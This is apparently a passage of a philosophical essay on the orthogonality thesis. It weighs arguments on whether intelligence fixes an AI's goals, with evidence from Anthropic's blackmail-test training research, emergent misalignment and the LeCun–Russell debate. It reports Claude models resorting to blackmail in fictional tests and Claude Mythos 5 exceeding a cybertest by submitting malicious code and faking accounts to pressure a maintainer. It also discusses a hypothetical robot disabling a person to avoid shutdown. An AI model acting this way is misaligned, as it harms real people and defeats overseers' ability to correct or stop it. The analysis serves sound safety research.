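The advice conversations worked best for their size, although they looked least like the test. In the test the model faced a dilemma and could take actions, while in the training examples it only advised a person who faced one. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. A model trained on the unrevised answers had a misbehaviour rate of 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right often teaches a model more than showing it the action.

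Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved scores on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the original test could easily have thought the problem was solved.

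Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, whether training for other skills had, or whether the safety training had left gaps. They favour the last explanation. Most of the safety examples for Claude 4 were ordinary conversations without tool use. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

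This led the researchers to change the model's expectations about AI characters. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which an AI behaves admirably, none of it specifically about blackmail. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. The researchers don't fully understand why the documents worked better than conversations with the same content. They also caution that a score of zero applies only to the situations they tested.

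The results do not mean that developers can now rely on good traits to spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, writing for another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models, judged that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have frequently affected only a few kinds of situation. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious method also failed to generalise and the successful ones took many attempts to find. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a model's words whether it has learned the intended motive or only how to behave in a familiar test.

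### What linked traits show

The experiments show that training a model to have one motive can also give it others, at least under current training methods. They do not yet show that any combination of motives is more efficient than another, which is what the strong form concerns. Suppose that whenever a developer trained a model to cheat at cards, it also became rude. Polite cheats would be hard to train by that method, but if someone managed to build one, it might play cards just as well.

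Linked traits could still matter for the strong form. If a model uses the same internal machinery for cheating and for rudeness, separating them might take up capacity it could otherwise use for playing cards. Taylor makes the similar but more general point that a goal takes less information to describe if it reuses existing parts of the mind. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train models with different goals using equal resources and compare how well each pursued its own goal. Kutasov and colleagues instead measured how often their models misbehaved.

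The answer wouldn't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis either way. Even if traits are linked in one kind of neural network, trained on one civilisation's writing, they might be separable in another kind of mind.

The evidence bears most directly on implementation dependence, which it mostly supports. Fine-tuning on a narrow task made some models behave worse across a broad range of situations, and training on conversations about ethical dilemmas made others behave better across a broad range. Their behaviour depends heavily on their developers' choices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every workable method leads to the same goal. However, these models are well short of superintelligence, and good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that a model has a good final goal.

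Bundling also complicates a common argument for pessimism. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion described goals compatible with human life as a tiny thread running through a vast space of possible goals, so almost any error in training would miss it. The participant acknowledged that the argument would fail if human values covered a large, fuzzy region instead. If decent motives tend to be bundled, a developer who teaches some of them well may get others without training for them, and the target is larger than the argument assumes. But emergent misalignment shows that bad motives can be bundled too, so a mistake in a small set of examples may affect behavior well beyond the task they covered.

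## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence leaves out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, which many critics consider essential. If a woman spent her life counting grains of sand and never asked why, most people would think she lacked some kind of intelligence, however well she counted. A superintelligence could presumably ask why it should pursue its goals, and it might act on the answer.

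### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

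Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but with "intelligence" used in a different sense in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have, including higher levels of it. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. An argument fails if a word changes meaning partway through, as "light" does in "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark."

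Müller and Cannon then try each sense of "intelligence" in both premises. For general intelligence, they compare a superintelligence with humans, who can reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on moral grounds, and then act differently. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to doubt that paperclips were worth it. They list four ways in which a superintelligence might differ: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but never act on the change. They think human experience counts against all four, so anyone who applies the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence needs substantial new arguments.

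Suppose the argument is about instrumental intelligence throughout. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is not a threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to recognise that someone could switch it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this moving outside the "frame" of the original problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to be like the general, and they ask why a machine that can widen the frame that far would stop before questioning its own goal.

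Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it apparently never concludes that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the others.

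The line looks less arbitrary given that the machine is searching for ways to win. The off switch is relevant because it affects whether the machine wins, whereas asking whether winning matters would not usually help it win. The general in their example also revises only a means, since he gives up the battle for the sake of the war without deciding that his country ought to lose. The example therefore shows that a dangerous machine must be able to revise its instrumental goals, but not that it would revise its final goal.

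Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. But the defender would then have to argue for this relativism, and would have trouble explaining why extinction is a risk and not just an outcome that some people dislike. The defender could also say that a machine might know what is right but have no motive to do it. They accept that this is possible, but think it needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. It is odd to call the thesis unnecessary here, because a machine that understands ethics and makes paperclips anyway is a standard illustration of it.

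They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also accept that they might be wrong about the main argument.

### Häggström's reply, case by case

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Miller and Yampolskiy on agents that change their own goals, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He takes the four possibilities in order and argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

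He rejects the first, that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, because humans can reflect on theirs and a superintelligence by definition exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

A superintelligence would think about its instrumental goals all the time, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. Häggström leaves open whether it would also think about its final goals. People seem to find it useful to step back and consider their lives from outside, and they do this more than other animals, but he thinks whether machines would do the same may depend on their design.

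He defends the third possibility, that a machine can reflect on its goals without revising them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

In exceptional cases, a machine can serve its old goal by adopting a new one. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that captures the maximiser and can read its code. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips than refusing.

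Häggström dismisses the fourth possibility, that a machine would revise its goal but not act on the new one, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. But a machine might still conclude that its goal was bad and keep pursuing it. Under Häggström's definition, this machine hasn't revised its goal, so it belongs under the third possibility, but Müller and Cannon would find it just as implausible there.

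The answer to the third possibility assumes that the machine judges everything, including itself, by one standard. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above such a narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible, which his opponents deny. The reply would also let him explain away any machine that changed its goal.

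Häggström has a better answer to the complaint about forbidden thoughts. A thought is accessible to a machine in the weak sense if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and in the strong sense if it can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

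He applies this to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the claim is false, because killing everyone has zero utility when the number of wins stays the same. If "utility" means the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can recognize that the claim is true and still disregard it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

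This explains where the line falls, provided that words like "better" have no meaning that would motivate every mind. Häggström also needs to explain why humans are more flexible, and he suggests that they try out different goals because they don't know clearly what they want. This fits someone who changes career twice before finding work that suits her, but it fits less well with a man who clearly knows he wants revenge and gives it up because he decides it is wrong.

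### Which kinds of moral internalism conflict with the thesis

Häggström accepts that his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Each claim is controversial among philosophers, and all three are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. For example, someone might give the first claim a probability of 60%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 30% if the first two are true, which makes the probability of all three about 13% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3). Häggström doesn't give probabilities for these claims. He argues only that the Tall Order might be false, so the chance that it is true lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe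 from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

The third claim is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement is linked to motivation. Whether a version of internalism conflicts with the weak form of the orthogonality thesis depends on how strong a link it claims.

| Version of internalism | Does it conflict with the weak form? |
|---|---|
| Someone who calls an act right is partly reporting a motive of their own to do it | No. A machine without the motive can understand how people use the word without making such a report itself. |
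| Anyone who judges an act right has some motive to do it, though other motives may be stronger | Not for a machine that makes no moral judgements. A machine that did make them could still want paperclips more. |
| Anyone who judges an act right will be motivated to do it if they are fully rational | Only if an excellent planner must also be fully rational in this sense. |
| What is right motivates any being that understands it, more strongly than anything else | Yes, if there are moral truths and every highly intelligent mind would come to understand them. |

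Arbital lists how someone who believes that what is right must motivate every mind could respond to the paperclip maximiser. They can look for a hidden flaw in the machine's description or refuse to call it intelligent. They can say that it doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it predicts perfectly what people will say about right and wrong, or that it must have a defect that makes it less capable. They can also conclude that nothing is right, since no argument moves every mind, or give up their original belief. The claim about a defect is the most useful, because engineers could test it by comparing how well machines with different goals predict and plan.

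Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not survive, because a machine that always did what was right would be safe for them only if their survival was right. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this might convert human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else is devoted to pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, although they don't advocate that position.

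### What a new definition would change

Some philosophers define rationality or intelligence so that it includes having reasonable ends. By that definition, a paperclip maximiser cannot be intelligent. Defenders of the thesis reply that the definition changes only what we call the machine. Arbital gives the example of a machine that can build Dyson spheres, structures that surround stars and capture their energy. Whether or not people call this machine intelligent, it has the same abilities and will use them in the same way.

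This reply also suggests a way to repair the argument that Müller and Cannon attack, which is to replace "intelligence" in both premises with "ability to achieve goals in the real world". The first premise is then that machines with far more of this ability than people are a realistic prospect, and that people could not control them. The second is that any level of this ability can go with any goals. Because both premises now use the same concept, the objection that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them no longer applies.

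The new wording doesn't make the premises true. Müller and Cannon can still hold that any machine able to outmanoeuvre people in every domain would also be able to rethink its goals, and would do so. That would be a claim about how minds work rather than what a word means, so a definition can't settle it. To support it, they might show that systems learn to understand people and to care about them by the same process, so that engineers couldn't easily get one without the other.

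### Petersen on vague goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen tried to show, without assuming that moral truths motivate every mind, how a machine might arrive at good goals. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from the vagueness of ordinary goals. An instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap when used. Nor does it specify whether an object still counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If only useful clips count, the machine has a reason to leave people alone. Programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out some of the answers.

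It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal. If it changes its goal for a reason, it seems to have had a deeper goal all along, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution draws on specificationism, the view that people often reason by making vague ends more definite. A man who wants a good life may gradually decide that for him this means teaching music. He reaches that answer by looking for a set of aims that fit together and fit what he knows about the world, not by deriving it from a more precise goal. Petersen calls this standard coherence.

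From there the argument has six steps:

1. A machine with a vague goal works out the details by looking for coherence.
2. Its plans must cohere over time, so it wants its future selves to share its goal.
3. Software can be copied, divided and rewritten, so there is no sharp difference between a machine's future self and a separate descendant that carries on its work.
4. The connection also runs backwards. Its makers aimed it at a goal, just as it aims its successors, so it should treat them as earlier versions of itself and consult their intentions.
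5. Its makers' goals are connected in the same way to other people's, again without sharp boundaries, so it ends up looking for a goal that coheres with everyone's.
6. Reasoning about what to do in the light of everyone's goals is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen supports the second step with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street had imagined a similar woman, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen infers that a future self with different final goals is arguably a different person.

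The fourth step is the weakest. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect how many paperclips there are, but it has no similar reason to care what its makers wanted just because they came first. A woman may discover that her parents had her so that somebody would run the family farm, but that doesn't oblige her to want to be a farmer. The makers' intentions would matter if the machine's goal referred to them from the start, as in "make whatever the company means by paperclips". But then the machine would consult its makers because they had designed it to, which would be an example of implementation dependence.

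Coherence may also be too weak a standard. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Similarly, a machine could coherently answer every question about what counts as a paperclip by choosing whichever definition was easiest to satisfy, and it might then fill the galaxy with tiny, flimsy clips.

Petersen points out another gap in his own argument. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, which would leave the machine nothing to work out. He is inclined to doubt that such a simple goal could support a superintelligence, but he isn't sure. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Each step of his argument could still be quite plausible, since six independent steps with a probability of 82% each have a joint probability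 of 0.82⁶, or about 30%.

### Loosemore and the literal machine

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who took Hibbard's side in the dispute over smiling faces, argued that a dangerous machine would recognise its own goal as an error. He says his argument depends only on logical consistency, not on human values. In his example, a machine told to maximise human pleasure decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that the plan results from a mistake in the machine's design, and in the usual story the machine ignores them.

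Loosemore thinks the story assumes a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question. A superintelligence would know its concepts were imprecise, its probabilities contained errors and it had cut some of its searches short. It would therefore believe it was fallible while acting as though it were infallible. Loosemore adds that a machine that ignored such evidence would presumably have ignored it throughout its development, and so could never have become intelligent enough to be a threat. He expects a superintelligence would instead notice the contradiction and ask for a better design.

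The standard reply is that a machine can know what its makers meant without being motivated to do it. One reader of Loosemore's essay imagined programmers who define benevolence by a rule called B001. The machine may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but it keeps maximising B001 because that is its goal.

Suppose B001 measures pleasure, and the machine expects a score of 90 if everyone is on the drip and 40 if people go on living as they do now. The programmers' protest is excellent evidence that they didn't want the drip, but not that it would score less than 90. If they pointed out that the drug stops working after a week, the machine would have a reason to reconsider, because the expected score would fall. It can therefore take its own fallibility seriously, check every factual assumption in the plan, and still go ahead without the contradiction Loosemore describes.

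Another reader asked whether a truth-seeking machine would come to care about real benevolence. It would probably learn what real benevolence is, but it could do so without caring about it, just as a historian can learn exactly what an extinct religion demanded without feeling any need to obey.

Loosemore's argument works for a machine that treats its written instructions only as evidence of what its makers want. For that machine, the protest shows that the plan has failed by its own standard. But the designers have to build in this attitude while the machine is still too simple to understand what they mean by it. A superintelligence could tell them exactly what they should have written, but it would already be running on the original version.

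Loosemore blamed the danger on one kind of design, in which a machine stores its goal as an explicit statement and calculates how well each plan satisfies it. He preferred systems more like neural networks, in which many weak constraints act together and no single one controls the system's behavior. He observed that the world's roughly seven billion human beings were general intelligences of this second kind, and that nobody had built one of the first.

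He was right to expect more from networks than from explicit logic. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks, and they usually interpret instructions sensibly. He also predicted that such designs would be inherently stable, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small amount of bad training can change a network's behavior across many subjects. His seven billion examples also include many people who understood what others wanted and ignored it.

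### Wang and Goertzel on goals that change

Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, who have spent their careers on designs for general intelligence, objected to the assumption that an intelligent system has a fixed goal. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), he argues that such a system has many goals, which compete and change over time. It derives new goals from the ones its designers gave it, but it can't keep checking whether each still serves its original purpose, so a derived goal may become independent and even conflict with the goal it came from.

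McCarthy had noticed the same tendency in people and wanted designers to prevent it in robots, whereas Wang regards it as a consequence of intelligence with limited resources. If Wang is right, a realistic machine that kept making paperclips as its only goal would be hard to build, which counts against the strong form of the thesis. That wouldn't make moral convergence more likely, because the machine would have lost track of why it was doing something rather than examined its old goal and found it unworthy.

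Goertzel, in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think of intelligent systems as reward maximisers, and so mistake the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general. He is more sympathetic to David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as an open-ended process in which a mind keeps reorganising itself as its surroundings change. He accepts that the arguments for danger have some logical basis, but thinks those who make them often show that a disaster is possible and then talk as though it were likely. An open-ended mind might well lose interest in making paperclips, but it might also stop valuing kindness, so Goertzel's view supports uncertainty about the outcome more than fear of one particular disaster.

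Häggström, building on a suggestion he credits to Armstrong, pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can come to rest. The orthogonality thesis implies that most points are possible resting places, while the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that there is only one. The number could also fall in between, or a path might never come to rest. If there were a few resting places, designers couldn't choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start the machine close to a good one.

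### Whether evolved intelligence comes with values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that real intelligence can't be separated from values. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste serves both as a prediction that the berry is poisonous and as a reason to reject it. Evolution has added many such mechanisms, from pain to social norms, which direct an animal's attention to whatever affects its survival. Heylighen therefore calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden".

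Heylighen then argues that any intelligence in the real world needs something similar, because it can't consider every possibility. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. If an AI system chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. No computer could evaluate them all, so a mind has to ignore almost everything, and he argues that it uses its values to decide what to ignore. The difficulty of identifying what is relevant is known as the frame problem, and Müller and Cannon's talk of frames also comes from it.

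Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Since people seldom write approvingly of murder, the models learn human norms along with human knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He says there is zero probability that a language model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would propose making paperclips out of people.

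Given such large numbers, a mind needs some way of deciding what is relevant, but it does not follow that it needs humane values. Chess programs play far better than any human without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they estimate which positions tend to lead to wins. What counts as relevant for them depends entirely on winning. A paperclip maximiser could learn in the same way which facts affect the supply of paperclips. Intelligence may well be value-laden, in that what a mind notices depends on what it wants, but intelligent minds could still want very different things.

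Heylighen's argument is stronger for language models, because they learn what is plausible from people. This is true of one method of building AI, so it bears more on implementation dependence than on which minds are possible. Learning from people also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Human writing includes many villains, and some Claude models used blackmail in the fictional tests that Kutasov and colleagues studied. Heylighen cites evidence that newer models reason better about moral dilemmas, but a model that answers ethical questions well may not act on its answers.

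### A model that attacked and called the attack harmful

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence on whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused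 no real-world harm.

Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in simulations and asked the model direct questions about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

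The model's written reasoning during the attacks complicates the obvious interpretation that it knew the attack was harmful and didn't care. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model decided that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was probably real. But it seems to have treated the developers on the site as part of the exercise. The institute's August report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

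So the model may instead have failed to apply what it knew. A driver can sincerely explain why texting at the wheel is dangerous, then do it an hour later after deciding that the road looks empty. The model's excuses fit this interpretation, because a machine indifferent to harm would not need them. But training may have taught the model to write acceptable reasons whatever drives its behaviour. A mistake about the facts is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the model attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

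On either interpretation, the finding refutes the claim that every system able to recognise an act as harmful will refrain from it, because one clear counterexample is enough. The finding also counts against the hope that a language model will follow human norms just because it has learned to state them.

The case is much weaker evidence about final goals. Solving the exercise may have been a final goal of the model, or the model may have been repeating habits that training had rewarded, without any stable goal. The behaviour of one model with its usual safeguards off also cannot show what a superintelligence would do.

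Someone who believes that moral understanding must motivate every mind can reply that Mythos 5 produced the right sentence without understanding the harm. That may be true, but they would then need a test of moral understanding other than good behaviour. Otherwise, their claim that understanding leads to good behaviour would be true by definition and would give no reason to expect a more capable machine to behave well.

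## Whether capable systems steer towards goals at all

Some researchers accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt that a capable machine would have a goal, in the sense of steering the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. Others agree that it might have one, but doubt it would resist shutdown unless somebody gave it a drive to survive.

### Robots without central goals

Around 1990 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots that had no stored goal like the one in the General Problem Solver. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he reported that they worked without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot was controlled by simple layers that ran at the same time and connected sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander, and some layers could override others.

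Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans. It had no central plan to coordinate its parts. The arm began to reach when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. If a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert gripped it and carried on as though it had found the can on its own.

Herbert didn't choose actions by predicting their results, as an agent does. An observer could still reasonably say that it wanted cans, since Newell's principle of rationality lets the observer ascribe whatever goals make sense of the behaviour. But this description would lead to some bad predictions. Something that badly wanted cans would object if somebody hid them or took out its batteries, and Herbert had no layer for responding to either.

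In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued that the design of computers had shaped researchers' models of thought, and that intelligence in animals was completely different. In a passage that Jordanous quotes in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine" but allowed partial models of the world. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he wrote that later robots in the same style used plans and goals, though not in the traditional central form.

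The can-collecting robot Herbert shows that behaviour can look purposeful without a stored goal. It is weak evidence about very capable machines, because collecting cans requires little foresight, whereas a machine developing a new drug would constantly meet situations that nobody had built a control layer to handle. But modern neural networks have no obvious place where a goal is stored either, so it is still reasonable to ask whether they have one.

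### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* telling readers not to fear the Terminator. They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, and that people confuse the two. LeCun then debated the article on Facebook with Stuart Russell and others, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio tried to find common ground. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange.

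Russell answered that a machine doesn't need a drive to dominate. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of shutdown is 1%. The robot expects a reward of 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button even though it has no hatred, ambition or fear of death.

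Zador asked why anyone should assume that this was the best plan, since people might retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2% chance that bystanders would smash the robot, its expected reward would fall to 0.98 and it would not press the button. Russell replied that he had only said what was optimal in the case he had defined. Both points are sound, because the robot gains from preventing shutdown in either version, but the risk outweighs the gain in the version with retaliation. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could switch off.

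LeCun's main reply was that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. If the objective also subtracted 10 for disabling a person, pressing the button would earn the robot 1 − 10 = −9. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there were too many such caveats to add one by one. The penalty in this example doesn't cover locking the person out of the kitchen, so a robot that could do that would again have an expected reward of 1.

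LeCun also replied that the robot has no further use for survival once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a task with a definite end, but the robot could still harm someone who gets in its way before it finishes. He proposed a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first if it went wrong, and expected this more specialised machine to win if the two had similar computing power. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the second machine might have bad objectives too.

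The participants also disagreed about what Facebook's history showed. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after problems appeared. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example shows that capable engineers can choose bad objectives and can also replace them, at least when the system doesn't resist.

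Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought they might agree on: nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when harm appears. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people couldn't modify. So LeCun and Russell largely agreed that a goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, but disagreed about whether people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

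LeCun also said that almost none of the AI systems of 2019 were autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their task "with no regards to the objective". Such a robot might deliver coffee reliably because it had been trained to, without calculating how to make sure that the coffee arrived.

That description fits current systems less well, since language models now work as agents that try one method after another until a task is done. Nobody had given the Claude models in Kutasov and colleagues' tests a survival instinct, but some resorted to blackmail and justified it with reasoning much like Russell's. They may have been imitating AI characters from fiction. The results count against LeCun's confidence that developers would build in adequate safeguards from the start, but Anthropic then found ways to reduce the behaviour, which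 is the kind of correction he expected.

### Pinker's charge of projection

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader version of LeCun and Zador's complaint. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that stories about AI taking over project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that humans combine intelligence with a desire for power because they evolved in competition with one another, and he sees no reason for a designed machine to do the same. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he adds that goals are separate from intelligence, since being clever is different from wanting something.

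Pinker's last point is close to the orthogonality thesis, although he finds it reassuring. He needs to deny only that intelligence gives a machine a will, whereas Samuel denied that a machine has one. Bostrom would agree with Pinker, since he also warned against reading human motives into machines.

The charge is fair against anyone who infers a wish for control directly from superior intelligence, as Turing seemed to do in 1951. It does not apply to Russell's robot, whose only human trait is having a job to finish. Pinker's better reply to Russell is the one LeCun gave, that people clever enough to build such a machine would not put it in charge without testing it.

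Language models complicate the charge of anthropomorphism because they learn from human writing. If a model picks up something like ambition from the people and characters in its training data, an observer who reports this isn't necessarily projecting.

### The coherence argument

Russell's robot has a goal because he gave it one. The coherence argument is more ambitious, because it is meant to show that any sufficiently capable machine will behave as if it were maximising a utility function.

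The argument starts from circular preferences. Suppose an agent choosing between train tickets prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome. It starts with an Oslo ticket and £90, and pays a trader £1 each time it swaps its ticket for one it prefers. After 90 swaps, it has spent all its money and has an Oslo ticket again.

The agent can protect itself by reversing one of its three preferences. If it decides it prefers Rome to Oslo, its preferences form a ranking with Rome at the top and Oslo at the bottom, and the trader can't lead it through a cycle of trades. The conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern added for gambles turn the ranking into a scale. If Rome has a value of 1 and Oslo a value of 0, and the agent is indifferent between a Paris ticket and a gamble with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of Oslo, then Paris must have a value of 0.7. These numbers are a utility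 function, and they determine how the agent will choose between any two gambles on the three cities.

The rest of the argument is that a highly intelligent agent would presumably notice it was giving up resources for nothing, and would correct its preferences if the loss was large enough to matter. Humans are unlikely to find a mistake that it has missed, so they should expect it to look like a maximiser of expected utility. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous because of instrumental convergence.

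### Shah's objection and the replies

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), replied that knowing a machine looks like a utility maximiser doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function scores an action 1 if it is what the machine would in fact do, given everything that has happened to it so far, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches for 1,000 steps would score 1,000, and any other behaviour would score less. The robot perfectly maximises this function, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

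The traveller's choices can be defended in the same way. If an outcome includes only the ticket and the money that the agent ends up with, paying to trade its way back to the original ticket is a pure loss. But if an outcome includes the whole history of events, the agent might simply like exchanging tickets, and so be paying for something it wants. The mathematics doesn't require an agent to care more about where it ends up than about how it gets there.

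Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about many different outcomes, without using any of it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would want to build such a machine, but he is objecting only to the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but contends that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. "It tries to win" is a much shorter description of a strong chess program than a list of its moves in every position, and it helps an observer predict how a new game will end. The utility function that Shah gives the twitching robot only lists its movements in another notation, so it doesn't help an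 observer predict what the robot will do. Simplicity of this kind is a reasonable test of whether a system has a goal, but it doesn't show that capable systems will pass the test.

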